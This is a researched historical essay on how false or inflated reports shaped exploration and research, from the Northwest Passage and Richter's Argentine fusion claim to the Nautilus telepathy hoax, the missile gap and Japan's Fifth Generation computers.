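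People who lived on the coast already knew that the strait now named after Juan de Fuca had two branches, one running north-west and the other south, and in 1789 they told Esteban José Martínez, the Spanish commander at Nootka. Martínez nevertheless speculated that the southern branch might lead to New Mexico or the Mississippi. In 1792 Spanish and British ships traced the waterways around Vancouver Island and found no passage through the continent.

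This left the river that the Fonte letter placed at 53°N still to be checked. James Colnett, an English fur trader, had let the Spanish copy a chart that seemed to show an opening there. In the summer of 1792 Jacinto Caamaño anchored nearby for about a month, and a pilot he sent up Douglas Channel found it closed. George Vancouver surveyed the same coast in 1793, 85 years after the letter appeared, and also found no passage.

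### What the letter changed

The voyages of the 1740s would probably have gone ahead without the letter. Dobbs published it more than a decade after he began lobbying, when Middleton had already returned. He may have known of it earlier, since Delisle had a copy by 1739, but he also had arguments from tides and whales. Moor and Smith went mainly to explore inlets that Middleton had missed. Ireland lists Henry Ellis, who wrote an account of their voyage, among the letter's defenders, but Wagner found that Ellis mentioned the letter only in passing. The letter may have helped Dobbs persuade Parliament to offer the reward, although his promises of trade and colonies gave members other reasons to vote for it.

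Its influence on the maps is much clearer, because Delisle said he had used it. It also gave Caamaño a particular place to search in 1792. But Spain wanted a survey of that coast for its negotiations with Britain, so someone would probably have gone there before long anyway.

Another false account diverted a voyage more directly. Lorenzo Ferrer Maldonado, a Spanish captain, claimed in about 1609 that he had sailed through a northern strait in 1588. In 1791 the Spanish naval minister ordered Alejandro Malaspina, who was leading a scientific expedition in the Pacific, to look for the strait. Malaspina had helped to stir up interest in the search, but he already believed that the only northern channel was Bering Strait, which ice made impassable. According to *The Northwest Campaign*, he had to set aside more useful projects for a search that used up money and time and caused physical suffering.

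### The open polar sea and the *Jeannette*

In the nineteenth century some geographers proposed another route, across the top of the world. They thought the ice formed a ring around an open polar sea, and a ship that broke through could sail on to the North Pole. The idea dated from the sixteenth century but had fallen out of favour as navigators kept meeting solid ice. Matthew Fontaine Maury, an American naval officer who studied ocean currents, and August Petermann, a German mapmaker, revived it. The claim was speculative rather than a hoax, since nobody had reached the pole and warm currents do flow north.

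Petermann, like Dobbs, responded to failure by suggesting another entrance. German expeditions between 1868 and 1870 found no way through along Greenland's east coast. He then recommended the waters between Svalbard and Novaya Zemlya, where he expected the Gulf Stream to thin the ice. An Austro-Hungarian expedition explored that region from 1872 to 1874 and discovered the islands of Franz Josef Land, but no open sea.

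That left Bering Strait, where supporters of the theory thought a warm current from Japan might open a path. George De Long, an American naval officer, sailed from San Francisco on 8 July 1879 in the *Jeannette*, a former British gunboat, with a crew of 33, including himself. James Gordon Bennett Jr., who owned the *New York Herald*, backed the expedition, and the US Navy oversaw it. Ice trapped the ship and carried it for nearly two years before crushing it. It sank on 13 June 1881, about 300 nautical miles north of Siberia. The whole crew got off alive and set out for the coast with three boats. Eight men disappeared in one of them, and 12 others, including De Long, died in the Lena Delta.

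Bennett might have paid for a polar expedition even without the theory of an open polar sea, because a race to the pole sold newspapers, and explorers kept trying to reach the pole after they had abandoned the theory. But the theory made the Bering Strait look like a sensible route.

De Long's voyage, though based on a mistaken theory of Arctic currents, produced evidence that led to a better one. In 1884 debris from the wreck of the *Jeannette* appeared on the south-west coast of Greenland, on the other side of the Arctic Ocean. The Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen inferred that a current carried the ice across, and had a ship, the *Fram*, built to withstand the pressure. He deliberately froze it into the ice in 1893. After 18 months he and a companion left on foot for the pole and got as far as 86°13.6′ north, then a record. The *Fram* drifted on and emerged in the North Atlantic in 1896.

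### Who lost and who gained

The backers of the 1746 voyage got neither the passage nor the reward, and they failed to break the Company's monopoly. Some others who promised to look for a passage had different aims. Pedro Porter y Casanate offered to search for one when he applied for a Spanish pearl-fishing concession in the Gulf of California. He obtained the concession in 1640 and kept to pearl fishing. Wagner records that he never searched for the passage.

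Crews had more to lose. Twenty of the *Jeannette*'s 33 men died, as did all 129 men who entered the Canadian Arctic on Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition. But by Franklin's time, few people in Britain still expected a useful trade route. The Navy wanted glory and scientific knowledge, so belief in an easy passage cannot account for all the deaths.

The peoples whose lands the explorers reached had no say in the expeditions. Frobisher's men seized four Inuit on his first two voyages and took them to England, where all four soon died. Spanish officers formally took possession of inhabited places on the Pacific coast, and Dobbs presented settlement as one of the benefits of his plan. The false reports explain only part of the harm, because the fur trade also brought outsiders, and English and American traders had reached the Pacific coast before the surveys that disproved Fonte's story.

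The search did benefit whalers and mapmakers. John Ross failed to find the passage in 1818, but whaling ships followed him into northern Baffin Bay. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Middleton, Christopher*, Middleton's 1743 map was the first to show the part of the Canadian North he had explored. Barr and Williams credit his voyage and Moor's with bringing Hudson Bay and its trade "into clearer focus". The Spanish and British surveys did the same for the Pacific coast.

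These gains make it hard to call the searches a net loss for everyone, but they do little to excuse the false claims. A government that wanted charts could have paid for a survey without promising a passage, and Malaspina could have spent his time on more useful work than looking for Maldonado's strait. Accurate charts also depended on explorers being willing to report that they had found no passage. Middleton did so, and Dobbs spent years trying to discredit him for it.

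## Two false reports that started research programmes: Argentine fusion and submarine telepathy

When an invention is falsely reported, somebody else may still manage to build it, whereas no search for a Northwest Passage could have found an easy route to Asia, because there wasn't one. In March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that a scientist working for him had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. He was wrong, but by July the US government was paying for fusion research at Princeton University.

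At the end of the 1950s, French magazines reported that the US Navy had tested telepathy aboard a submarine. These reports were false too, and they seem to have helped telepathy researchers in the Soviet Union. American intelligence agencies monitored the Soviet work and later ran a psychic programme of their own.

### What Richter claimed

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, into heavier ones and releases energy. It powers the sun. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which in practice means heating the fuel to tens of millions of degrees.

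Ronald Richter, an Austrian, arrived in Argentina in August 1948, when Perón's government was recruiting German-speaking scientists and engineers. Eight days later the aircraft designer Kurt Tank introduced him to Perón, who later said that Richter had explained all the secrets of nuclear physics to him in half an hour. Perón gave Richter a laboratory and, after a fire damaged it and Richter blamed saboteurs, a more secluded site on Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake. The building work caused a national shortage of bricks and cement. Richter then had the main reactor, a concrete cylinder 12 metres wide, torn down because of a crack.

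Richter experimented in a smaller cylinder, about 2 metres across, feeding in lithium and hydrogen and then passing an electric spark through them. To find the temperature, he photographed the spectrum of the light. Atoms moving towards or away from an observer shift the colour of their light slightly, and they move faster in a hotter gas, so its spectral lines are broader. On 16 February 1951 the lines seemed broad enough to indicate fusion temperatures. A week later a technician suggested that the photographic plate had accidentally tilted during setup. Richter refused to repeat the run for him, and soon had the reactor taken apart to make way for a new design.

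Perón announced the success on 24 March, just before a meeting of leaders from across the Americas. He said Argentina would sell energy in containers the size of a milk bottle. Richter was more careful the next day. He told reporters that his results were on a small scale, and he declined to say whether the method would work in industry.

Most physicists abroad dismissed the announcement. Hans Thirring, who directed an institute for theoretical physics in Vienna, put the odds at 99 to 1 that it had happened only in the imagination of a crank or a fraud. Few people in Argentina could check the claim. *Nuclear Weapons in Regional Contexts* (2015) counts about fifteen physicists in the country in the early 1940s, including advanced graduate students, and Perón had since driven more than 1,000 professors of all subjects out of the universities. Richter's experiments were also secret, and no part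 of them ever appeared in print, according to Physics Today's *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work*.

### How the reviewers found the error

In 1952 the naval officer who had taken over supervising the project persuaded Perón to investigate it. Perón sent him to the island in September with a priest, two engineers and José Balseiro, a young physicist the government had called back from England.

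Balseiro calculated that fusion would need a temperature of about 40 million degrees, but the middle of Richter's electric arc could have reached at most 100,000. He also noticed that Richter's radiation detectors responded whenever the arc fired, even with no fuel in the reactor. The panel's own detectors showed little activity throughout.

One of the engineers, Mario Bancora, worked out why. *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive* (Luzuriaga, 2005) translates the end of his report. Richter had built a "singing arc", a device then about fifty years old in which an electric arc makes a circuit oscillate, sometimes audibly. Early radio engineers had used such arcs to send signals more than 500 kilometres, and the electrical disturbance they produce sets off Geiger counters. Adding hydrogen raises the frequency and strengthens the counters' response, so it would have looked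 as though the fuel was reacting. Bancora built the same circuit in his own laboratory, put a Geiger counter a metre and a half away, and got the same result.

Two more physicists reviewed the findings and Richter's reply, and sided with the panel. When soldiers occupied the island in November, they found that many of the instruments were not connected. Argentine writers often call Richter a con man, but Luzuriaga thinks he deceived himself, because he did no follow-up experiments. Luzuriaga adds that secrecy and the physicists' distrust of the government had protected Richter from earlier criticism.

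After Perón's fall in 1955, officials put the cost at 62.5 million pesos, about $15 million at the time. A later estimate of $300 million in 2003 dollars is nearly three times as high after adjusting for inflation, so the true figure is uncertain. Once Perón had Richter, the government also lost interest in the serious nuclear research group that the physicist Enrique Gaviola had been pressing for since 1946. But Balseiro proposed using the island's equipment for a physics institute in nearby Bariloche, and the institute now bears his name.

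### Spitzer's response

Lyman Spitzer, who chaired Princeton's astronomy department, heard the news from his father just before leaving for a skiing holiday in Aspen. He did not believe the newspaper reports, because Richter's apparatus could not have supplied enough energy to heat the gas. He spent part of the holiday thinking about what would work.

The main difficulty is holding the fuel. A gas at fusion temperatures cools when it touches a solid wall. But its particles are electrically charged and follow magnetic field lines, so a suitable field can keep them away from the wall. In a straight tube, they escape at the ends. If the tube is bent into a ring, they drift sideways and hit the wall. Spitzer proposed twisting the ring into a figure of eight, so that the drift in one bend cancels the drift in the other. He called the machine a stellarator.

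The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, heard Spitzer's proposal on 11 May 1951, less than seven weeks after Perón's announcement, and began funding it on 1 July (Stix, 1998, *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton*). The first grant was $50,000. The publicity about Richter had made it easier for Spitzer to get a hearing.

Stix, who built stellarators at Princeton, calls the news from Argentina "an important stimulus". He also says that Spitzer and the physicist John Wheeler were already thinking about thermonuclear physics early that year. Wheeler was working on the hydrogen bomb. *Princeton and Fusion Energy*, a recollection in Princeton Alumni Weekly, describes how the two men divided the new Project Matterhorn, with Wheeler taking the bomb and Spitzer the stellarator. So Spitzer had the knowledge and a colleague in the field before he heard of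 Richter. He might well have reached the same idea a year or two later, but the timing is hard to explain without the announcement.

The effect on other laboratories was less direct. British researchers had been experimenting since 1947 with the "pinch", in which a strong current squeezes a gas with its own magnetic field, but officials had repeatedly refused them money for a larger machine. James Tuck had taken the idea to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1950. When he heard about Spitzer's proposal, he applied for money too. The Commission turned him down, but the director of Los Alamos gave him $50,000. News of the American work then helped the British get their larger machine. By then they were responding to a real programme, though a false report had hurried it along.

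In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov, who led the atomic bomb project, and his colleague Igor Golovin had also drawn up a plan for fusion research before the announcement. The usual account is that the officials in charge of funding showed little interest until they read about Huemul, then changed their minds at once. If that is right, Richter gave the Soviet scientists no new ideas but did get them their money sooner, though it is unclear how much sooner. They could not have openly cited Princeton's work instead, because the Americans kept their programme secret for years. When the Commission declassified it, Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyman Spitzer Jr. \*38's Stellarator* (1958) said that even people at Princeton might be surprised by how much of the work was going on there.

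### What the fusion work produced

The first stellarator was a glass tube 5 centimetres wide and about 3.5 metres long. Stix says it began operating early in 1953, while ITER's *Proyecto Huemul* says it was ready that autumn. By August 1954 Spitzer and a team of engineers had written a 281-page study of a full-sized power station, whose magnet coils alone would weigh 20,000 tons. The plan was at least as ambitious as anything Perón had promised, but Spitzer's team described the design as optimistic and highly tentative, and showed their calculations.

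The optimism was misplaced. A later machine, started in 1958, never held its hot gas for more than a few tens of microseconds. Its larger successor, started in 1961, also lost gas far too quickly. In 1969 Princeton converted it into a tokamak, a ring-shaped design in which a current through the gas helps to confine it. Spitzer had described this design in a January 1952 paper and rejected it, partly because he expected the current to make the gas unstable.

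None of these machines generated useful power, but they taught physicists a great deal about hot gases in magnetic fields. In 1998 Stix wrote that the field had thousands of experts. ITER, the international project to build a large fusion reactor in France, traces its history to Spitzer's first machine and calls Huemul "the prank that started it all". This gives Richter too much credit, because the British had started work on fusion four years before Perón's announcement.

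### Telepathy aboard the *Nautilus*

The second report concerned the USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so navies have trouble sending messages to submerged submarines. A claim to have found another method was bound to interest people.

In February 1960 the French popular science magazine *Science et Vie* published "The Secret of the *Nautilus*" by Gerald Messadié. Other French magazines had carried similar stories in 1959. According to Ebon's summary in *Psychic Studies* (1986), the article said that the submarine had been in telepathic contact with a naval base in Maryland and that 70 per cent of the mental signals had got through. The US Navy denied the story, but readers who thought the tests were secret would have expected a denial.

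Ebon, a writer on parapsychology (the study of supposed psychic powers), visited Messadié about twenty years later. Messadié freely admitted that he had been young and overenthusiastic and had fallen for a hoax. He had got his material from Jacques Bergier, a writer born in Odessa who claimed to have worked in intelligence. Ebon never found out why Bergier had done it.

Meanwhile, the story kept circulating, and in September 1963 a London newspaper, the *Daily Sketch*, printed a version that the rationalist Abraham Kovoor investigated in *Abraham Kovoor's Case Diary* (2012). By then the story included a precise starting date for the tests, 25 July 1959. The article was mainly about Leonid Vasiliev, a physiologist in Leningrad, and said that he linked his own experiments with those on the *Nautilus*. A reader could easily have concluded that two governments had independently found the same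 thing.

### Vasiliev and Soviet support

Vasiliev had believed in telepathy long before anyone wrote about the *Nautilus*. According to an essay by Eugene Kuchinov, Vasiliev ran a telepathy laboratory from 1932 to 1937. He expected to find that thoughts travelled as electromagnetic waves, like radio. But his results did not get worse when he put metal shielding around the sender or the receiver, which should have blocked such waves. An obvious possibility is that nothing was travelling between them, but Vasiliev did not draw that conclusion.

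Vasiliev's difficulty was political as well as scientific, because Soviet Marxists associated telepathy with religion and mysticism. In *Mysterious Phenomena of the Human Psyche*, a 1959 book for general readers, he argued that materialists had to test such phenomena, because refusing would leave the subject to their opponents. The first edition sold out quickly, and the US Air Force had the third translated in 1967.

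Ebon says that Soviet parapsychologists seized on the *Nautilus* report and said, in effect, "Look what these Americans are doing!" The timing is consistent with his account, since a parapsychology laboratory opened in 1960 at Leningrad University, where Vasiliev was a professor, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Leonid Vasiliev*. But Vasiliev was already reviving the subject in public, having published his book shortly before the French stories appeared, and Ebon also credits the more relaxed political climate under Nikita Khrushchev. The hoax probably helped Vasiliev win an argument he had already begun, but without documents from the officials who approved the laboratory, nobody can say whether they would have approved it anyway.

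Vasiliev died in 1966, but the work continued. In one well-known series of tests, an actor tried to send dots and dashes to a biophysicist by imagining beating him up. The newspaper *Moskovskaya Pravda* reported a success, but no scientific journal published the details. Other Soviet reports left out so much that nobody could repeat the experiments. The Popov Institute in Moscow closed its telepathy laboratory in 1975 and reopened it under another name in 1978, apparently with closer military and secret-service control.

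### The American programme

Americans heard about this in fragments. Psi Encyclopedia's *Psi Research in Russia* says a popular 1970 book, *Psychic Discoveries Behind the Iron Curtain*, aroused considerable interest in the West. The American columnist Jack Anderson later wrote that the Soviets were outspending the United States by at least 70 to 1 on "occult research". Ebon thought such figures were worthless, because probably nobody, even in the Soviet Union, knew the total.

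Jacques Bergier, who had given Messadié the story about the *Nautilus*, helped to convince people in the Soviet Union that the Americans were using telepathy. He later became a source for Americans worried about Soviet psychic research. *Is ESP Really Part of a Soviet Secret Weapon?*, a newspaper article from the late 1970s by the journalist Flora Lewis, cited him as a French scientist and former intelligence agent who had written that extrasensory perception might be used for spying, for thought control or as a weapon. The article, which ended up in American intelligence files, also reported an émigré physicist's claim that the Soviet Union was doing secret psychic research for what looked like military and police purposes.

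The CIA had begun its own programme in 1972, paying for research at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California on "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe places one has never visited. The CIA dropped out in 1977, but other agencies carried on, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was directly involved from about 1985. In the 1990s the programme was called Star Gate. According to UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence*, the basic research cost $20 million over 20 years.

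The *Nautilus* hoax probably deserves little of the blame for this. Analysing foreign psychic research was one of the programme's three objectives, so American officials clearly cared what the Soviets were doing. But the official review, *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), says that the government was interested mainly because it hoped to collect intelligence in this way. The SRI researchers thought the work might never have received support without three apparent successes early on. In one, a viewer supposedly named codewords from a secret site in West Virginia, which led to a security investigation. The hoax, twelve years earlier, may have contributed to the Soviet activity that made officials curious, but the connection is too indirect to support a stronger claim. Overestimates of a rival's weapons have influenced spending much more directly.

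### The 1995 evaluation

In 1995 Congress wanted the CIA to take over Star Gate. The agency first hired the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, to find out whether the programme was worth having. The reviewers included Jessica Utts, a statistician who had written favourably about paranormal explanations, and Ray Hyman, a sceptical psychologist.

In the later experiments, a viewer tried to describe a photograph chosen at random from a collection taken from *National Geographic*. A judge who did not know which photograph was the target then compared the description with five photographs and ranked them, giving 1 to the best match and 5 to the worst. If viewers were only guessing, the target's average rank would be 3. The researchers measured how far they did better than this with

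effect size = (3 − average rank) / √2,

where √2 is the standard deviation of a rank that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. An effect size of 0 is what chance would produce. Social scientists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, which here mean average ranks of 2.72 and 2.29.

Utts (1995), in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, found small to medium effects and concluded that by the standards of any other science "psychic functioning has been well established". She argued for judging a replication by its effect size rather than its statistical significance. Suppose a method for producing baby boys gives 70 boys in 100 births. The probability of doing that well by chance is 0.0001. A second trial with 7 boys in 10 births has the same success rate, but the probability is 0.19, so it looks like a failure. Because other laboratories had found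 psychic effects of about the same size, Utts thought that neither flaws nor fraud could readily explain them. She saw little point in further experiments to prove that the ability existed, and wanted researchers to study how it worked.

Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, agreed that the results were too large and consistent to be flukes, and that the recent experiments avoided the obvious mistakes of the early ones. But an effect size only measures how far results depart from chance, and many things can cause such a departure, so two laboratories may get the same effect size for different reasons. He also noted that over twenty years of secret work had produced only ten adequate experiments, all from what was effectively one laboratory, and that outsiders had had no chance to repeat them. Parapsychologists had been announcing indisputable proof since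 the 1880s, and each generation had quietly dropped the previous generation's proof.

Hyman's argument is stronger. Utts showed that the results needed an explanation, but she reached a psychic one largely by ruling out the ordinary ones people had thought of. Mumford and colleagues made a similar point about the design of the experiments. The researchers had used the same viewers, judge and photographs, so nobody could separate the effects of each. The American Institutes for Research's draft, *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995), said that the experiments had not identified the origins of the phenomenon. The final version, a week later, added "if, indeed, it exists at all".

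There was much less doubt about whether the remote viewing reports were useful. The people who had requested them said they sometimes got the general background right but lacked the specific facts needed. No one had ever used the information to guide an intelligence operation. The reviewers recommended against continuing, and the programme ended that year.

### When false news speeds real research

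Each report described a secret success in another country and gave some scientists who already wanted money for research in that field a new argument for it. The results differed mainly because fusion is physically possible and nobody has shown that telepathy is. Neither Perón nor Messadié knew enough to tell whether what he reported was possible, so neither deserves credit or blame for that difference.

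Spitzer never believed Richter. The general idea was enough for him even though Richter's details were wrong, as with Bostrom's idea hazards. A prompt correction would therefore have done little to stop Spitzer, who had already rejected Richter's claim before he reached Aspen. It would have mattered more to officials, who were more likely to pay for fusion research while the subject was in the news. By the time Balseiro and Bancora exposed the error in September 1952, Princeton had been receiving money for over a year and no longer needed Richter's claim to justify the funding.

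Fusion researchers could tell when their machines were failing. A machine that lost its hot gas within microseconds could not work as a power station, and Princeton eventually gave up its favourite design. Remote viewing had no equivalent test that both supporters and critics accepted. In 1988 a National Research Council panel found little or no support for it, but the programme ran for another seven years, with new experiments meant to answer the panel's criticisms.

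Richter's false announcement sped up work on fusion power, which most people would like to have, but a false announcement could speed up work on a weapon in the same way. Argentina also paid for the mistake without getting much of the benefit. It spent at least $15 million on Huemul and got some second-hand equipment for a new institute, while Spitzer got his stellarator for an initial $50,000.

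## Overestimated rivals: the missile gap and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In December 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had four launchers. By then, American politicians had warned of a "missile gap" for years, and one of them, John F. Kennedy, had become president.

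Twenty years later Japan announced a "Fifth Generation" of computers that would reason, and several governments started research programmes in response. These alarms had a better basis than Perón's announcement or the story about the *Nautilus*, because the Soviet Union and Japan were both doing real work. People misjudged how much the two countries would achieve and how soon.

### Where the number 500 came from

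An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and in the 1950s nobody had a defence against one. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested its first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

The forecast of 500 missiles grew out of an earlier false alarm about bombers. The journalist Fred Kaplan explains how in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of material on the missile gap. The US Air Force had assumed that a Moscow factory built its Bison bombers in batches of ten. CIA economists studied photographs of the planes and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building batches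 of five, so the Soviets were producing only about half as many Bisons as the Americans had thought.

The Soviets launched Sputnik just as the forecast of their bomber numbers was proving wrong. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. An estimate in November 1957 predicted that the Soviets would have 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. The December estimate brought the date forward again. A talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls it the greatest overestimate of the period.

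Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error. On 5 February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The claim was false, but *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, reports that two CIA officials accepted it as fact in a paper that June.

### What the missile tests suggested

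The best check on the forecast was to count Soviet test flights, which American radar and other sensors could detect. By August 1958 the CIA had counted six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas ICBM, believed the true number was much higher. He and Senator Stuart Symington took the matter to CIA director Allen Dulles. Dulles had a committee investigate, and it found no missing tests. Lanphier's number may have been higher because his sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles.

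Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction, however. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so a country that had carried out six could hardly have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier trusted the forecast and concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but the agency trusted its count and slowly came to doubt the forecast. Its panel of outside missile experts had expected 30 to 40 tests by July 1959, but the total was 25 when they met in August. They decided that the Soviets were proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, although they still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

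In February 1960 the agencies issued a new forecast. It counted launchers, since a missile without one is no immediate threat. Parkinson and Potter compare it with the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
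| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts had assumed that the Soviets would deploy large numbers of the SS-6, the missile they were testing. But its super-cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment. The Americans later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

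A CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), shows that in 1960 the CIA expected the Soviets to have 150 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected 200 and the Army and Navy expected 50. Kaplan writes that very few people in the CIA or the Air Force took such low numbers seriously. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a motive to play down the threat, and the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. The Army and Navy forecast was still the most accurate of the three, although it was more than twelve times the actual number.

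By April 1960 the agencies had not identified a single operational missile site outside the Soviet test ranges. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, estimated that 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and the Soviets could hardly have hidden them all. But American planes had photographed only part of the country, and the analysts decided that the lack of firm evidence did not rule out missile sites. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, gave briefings with photographs of barns and medieval monasteries where the Soviets were supposedly hiding missiles.

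### The gap becomes a public issue

Both critics and defenders of President Eisenhower used the agencies' leaked forecasts in public. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told a congressional committee that there was no missile gap. He explained that intelligence analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do, as before. This sounded to Democrats like a trick to make the problem disappear. Later that month Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to explain why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed". Dulles answered repeatedly that the CIA also had more evidence than before.

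Eisenhower had good reasons for doubting the gap but kept them secret. He had asked an aide to find out why the bombers in the earlier forecast had never appeared, so he knew how that forecast had gone wrong. He also knew about the U-2 spy planes, which had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 without Congress's knowledge. Symington and his allies heard mainly the Air Force's numbers, so they assumed that officials who denied the gap were either dishonest or foolish.

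Secrecy also misled experts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving its annual estimates to contractors, so RAND's analysts got their figures from the Air Force. They had read forecasts of 500 Soviet missiles and thought they were being more than cautious when they checked whether their conclusions still held with 250 or 150. They did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

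Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but it would be unfair to say that he made it up. The CIA talking paper confirms that the official forecast of 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 had hardly changed by election day. According to Military Wiki, Dulles briefed Kennedy on the differing estimates in July, so Kennedy probably knew that the experts disagreed. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) assumes that the gap influenced the election. Kennedy won by fewer than 120,000 votes, so almost any issue could have made the difference, but the narrow margin is not evidence that the missile gap did.

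### How the error came to light

On 1 May 1960 a U-2 set out to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Soviet forces shot it down on the way and captured its pilot, Gary Powers. Eisenhower ended the flights, and the Americans lost one of their best sources of evidence six months before the election. Parkinson and Potter say the missile gap controversy led directly to this failure.

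Satellites soon replaced the U-2 flights. The first to return usable film, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In October a missile exploded at the Soviet test range and killed or injured hundreds of people. Analysts gradually worked out that it was a new design, so the Soviets were less likely to mass-produce the old one. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that his missile force hardly existed.

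On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, claiming that the Soviets already had about 50. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the agencies' conclusions, including a forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The actual number was 91, so the analysts could forecast well once they had seen the sites. On 25 September 1961 the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the missile gap, leaked the new estimate in the *Washington Post*.

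### How much of the American build-up the gap explains

By the late 1960s the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, a few dozen larger ones and a fleet of submarines armed with Polaris missiles. Many of the plans for these weapons were older than the missile gap. Eisenhower had given ICBMs top priority in 1955, and the Navy had started work on Polaris in 1956. Bird and Bird say the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes after the Soviet successes of 1957. But the Soviets had in fact tested an ICBM first, and an accurate forecast would have included that.

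The build-up also continued after the people in charge had learned that the gap did not exist. In February 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for money to speed up Polaris and expand production of the Minuteman. The expansion continued after the September estimate too. The Air Force wanted as many missiles as it could get, and John D. Gresham, a military history writer, cites a Strategic Air Command figure of 10,000 Minutemen, ten times the number built.

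Another respectable argument for new missiles did not depend on which side had more. In 1959 Albert Wohlstetter of RAND warned that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate. Putting missiles in submarines and underground silos was a sensible answer. But Wohlstetter thought the problem was urgent partly because of the same inflated forecasts.

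The false forecasts probably made the American programmes larger and faster, especially between 1958 and 1961, but the United States would almost certainly have built hundreds of missiles without them. The alarm of 1957 also brought more money for students and for science and engineering, though most of this was a response to Sputnik, which was real. Correcting the error late still had some value, because it gave officials a sounder basis for deciding what to buy in 1962 and 1963.

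The worst effect may have been on Soviet plans. In September 1961 the American analysts expected these plans to depend increasingly on what the United States did, including how many protected missile sites it built. If they were right, the United States gave the Soviets a reason to build a large missile force when it armed itself against one that did not exist. This would resemble Merton's example of two nations that arm because each expects a war. Khrushchev's boasts would then have helped create the American superiority he wanted to conceal.

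The Manhattan Project shows that a government can overestimate a rival without any publicity. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler reasonably feared that he would get a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and had reduced its support. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when an American intelligence team captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The project cost about $2 billion, and neither voters nor newspapers had pressed for it. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have resigned because there was no German bomb. Keeping quiet about a rival's supposed weapon may prevent a public panic, but it does little good if the people who control the budget already believe in the weapon.

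### What Japan announced

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese researchers presented plans for a new kind of computer. The following April, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute to build it. Engineers traditionally divided computers into four generations by their components, from valves to dense silicon chips. The fifth generation would instead be distinguished by its ability to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages.

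The new machines would run logic programs. A logic program gives the computer facts and rules from which to draw conclusions, rather than the usual list of steps to carry out. For example, given the fact that Kyoto is in Japan and the rule that everything in Japan is in Asia, the computer can infer that Kyoto is in Asia. A hard question may take millions of inferences, because the computer has to try many rules that lead nowhere. It can often try several rules at once, so the Japanese planned to divide the work among many processors running in parallel. They aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second, thousands of times faster than existing machines.

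The Fifth Generation plan was speculative, because nobody had shown that faster inference would enable a computer to understand speech or translate well. But foreign readers could easily mistake an ambitious target for a forecast, especially because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips.

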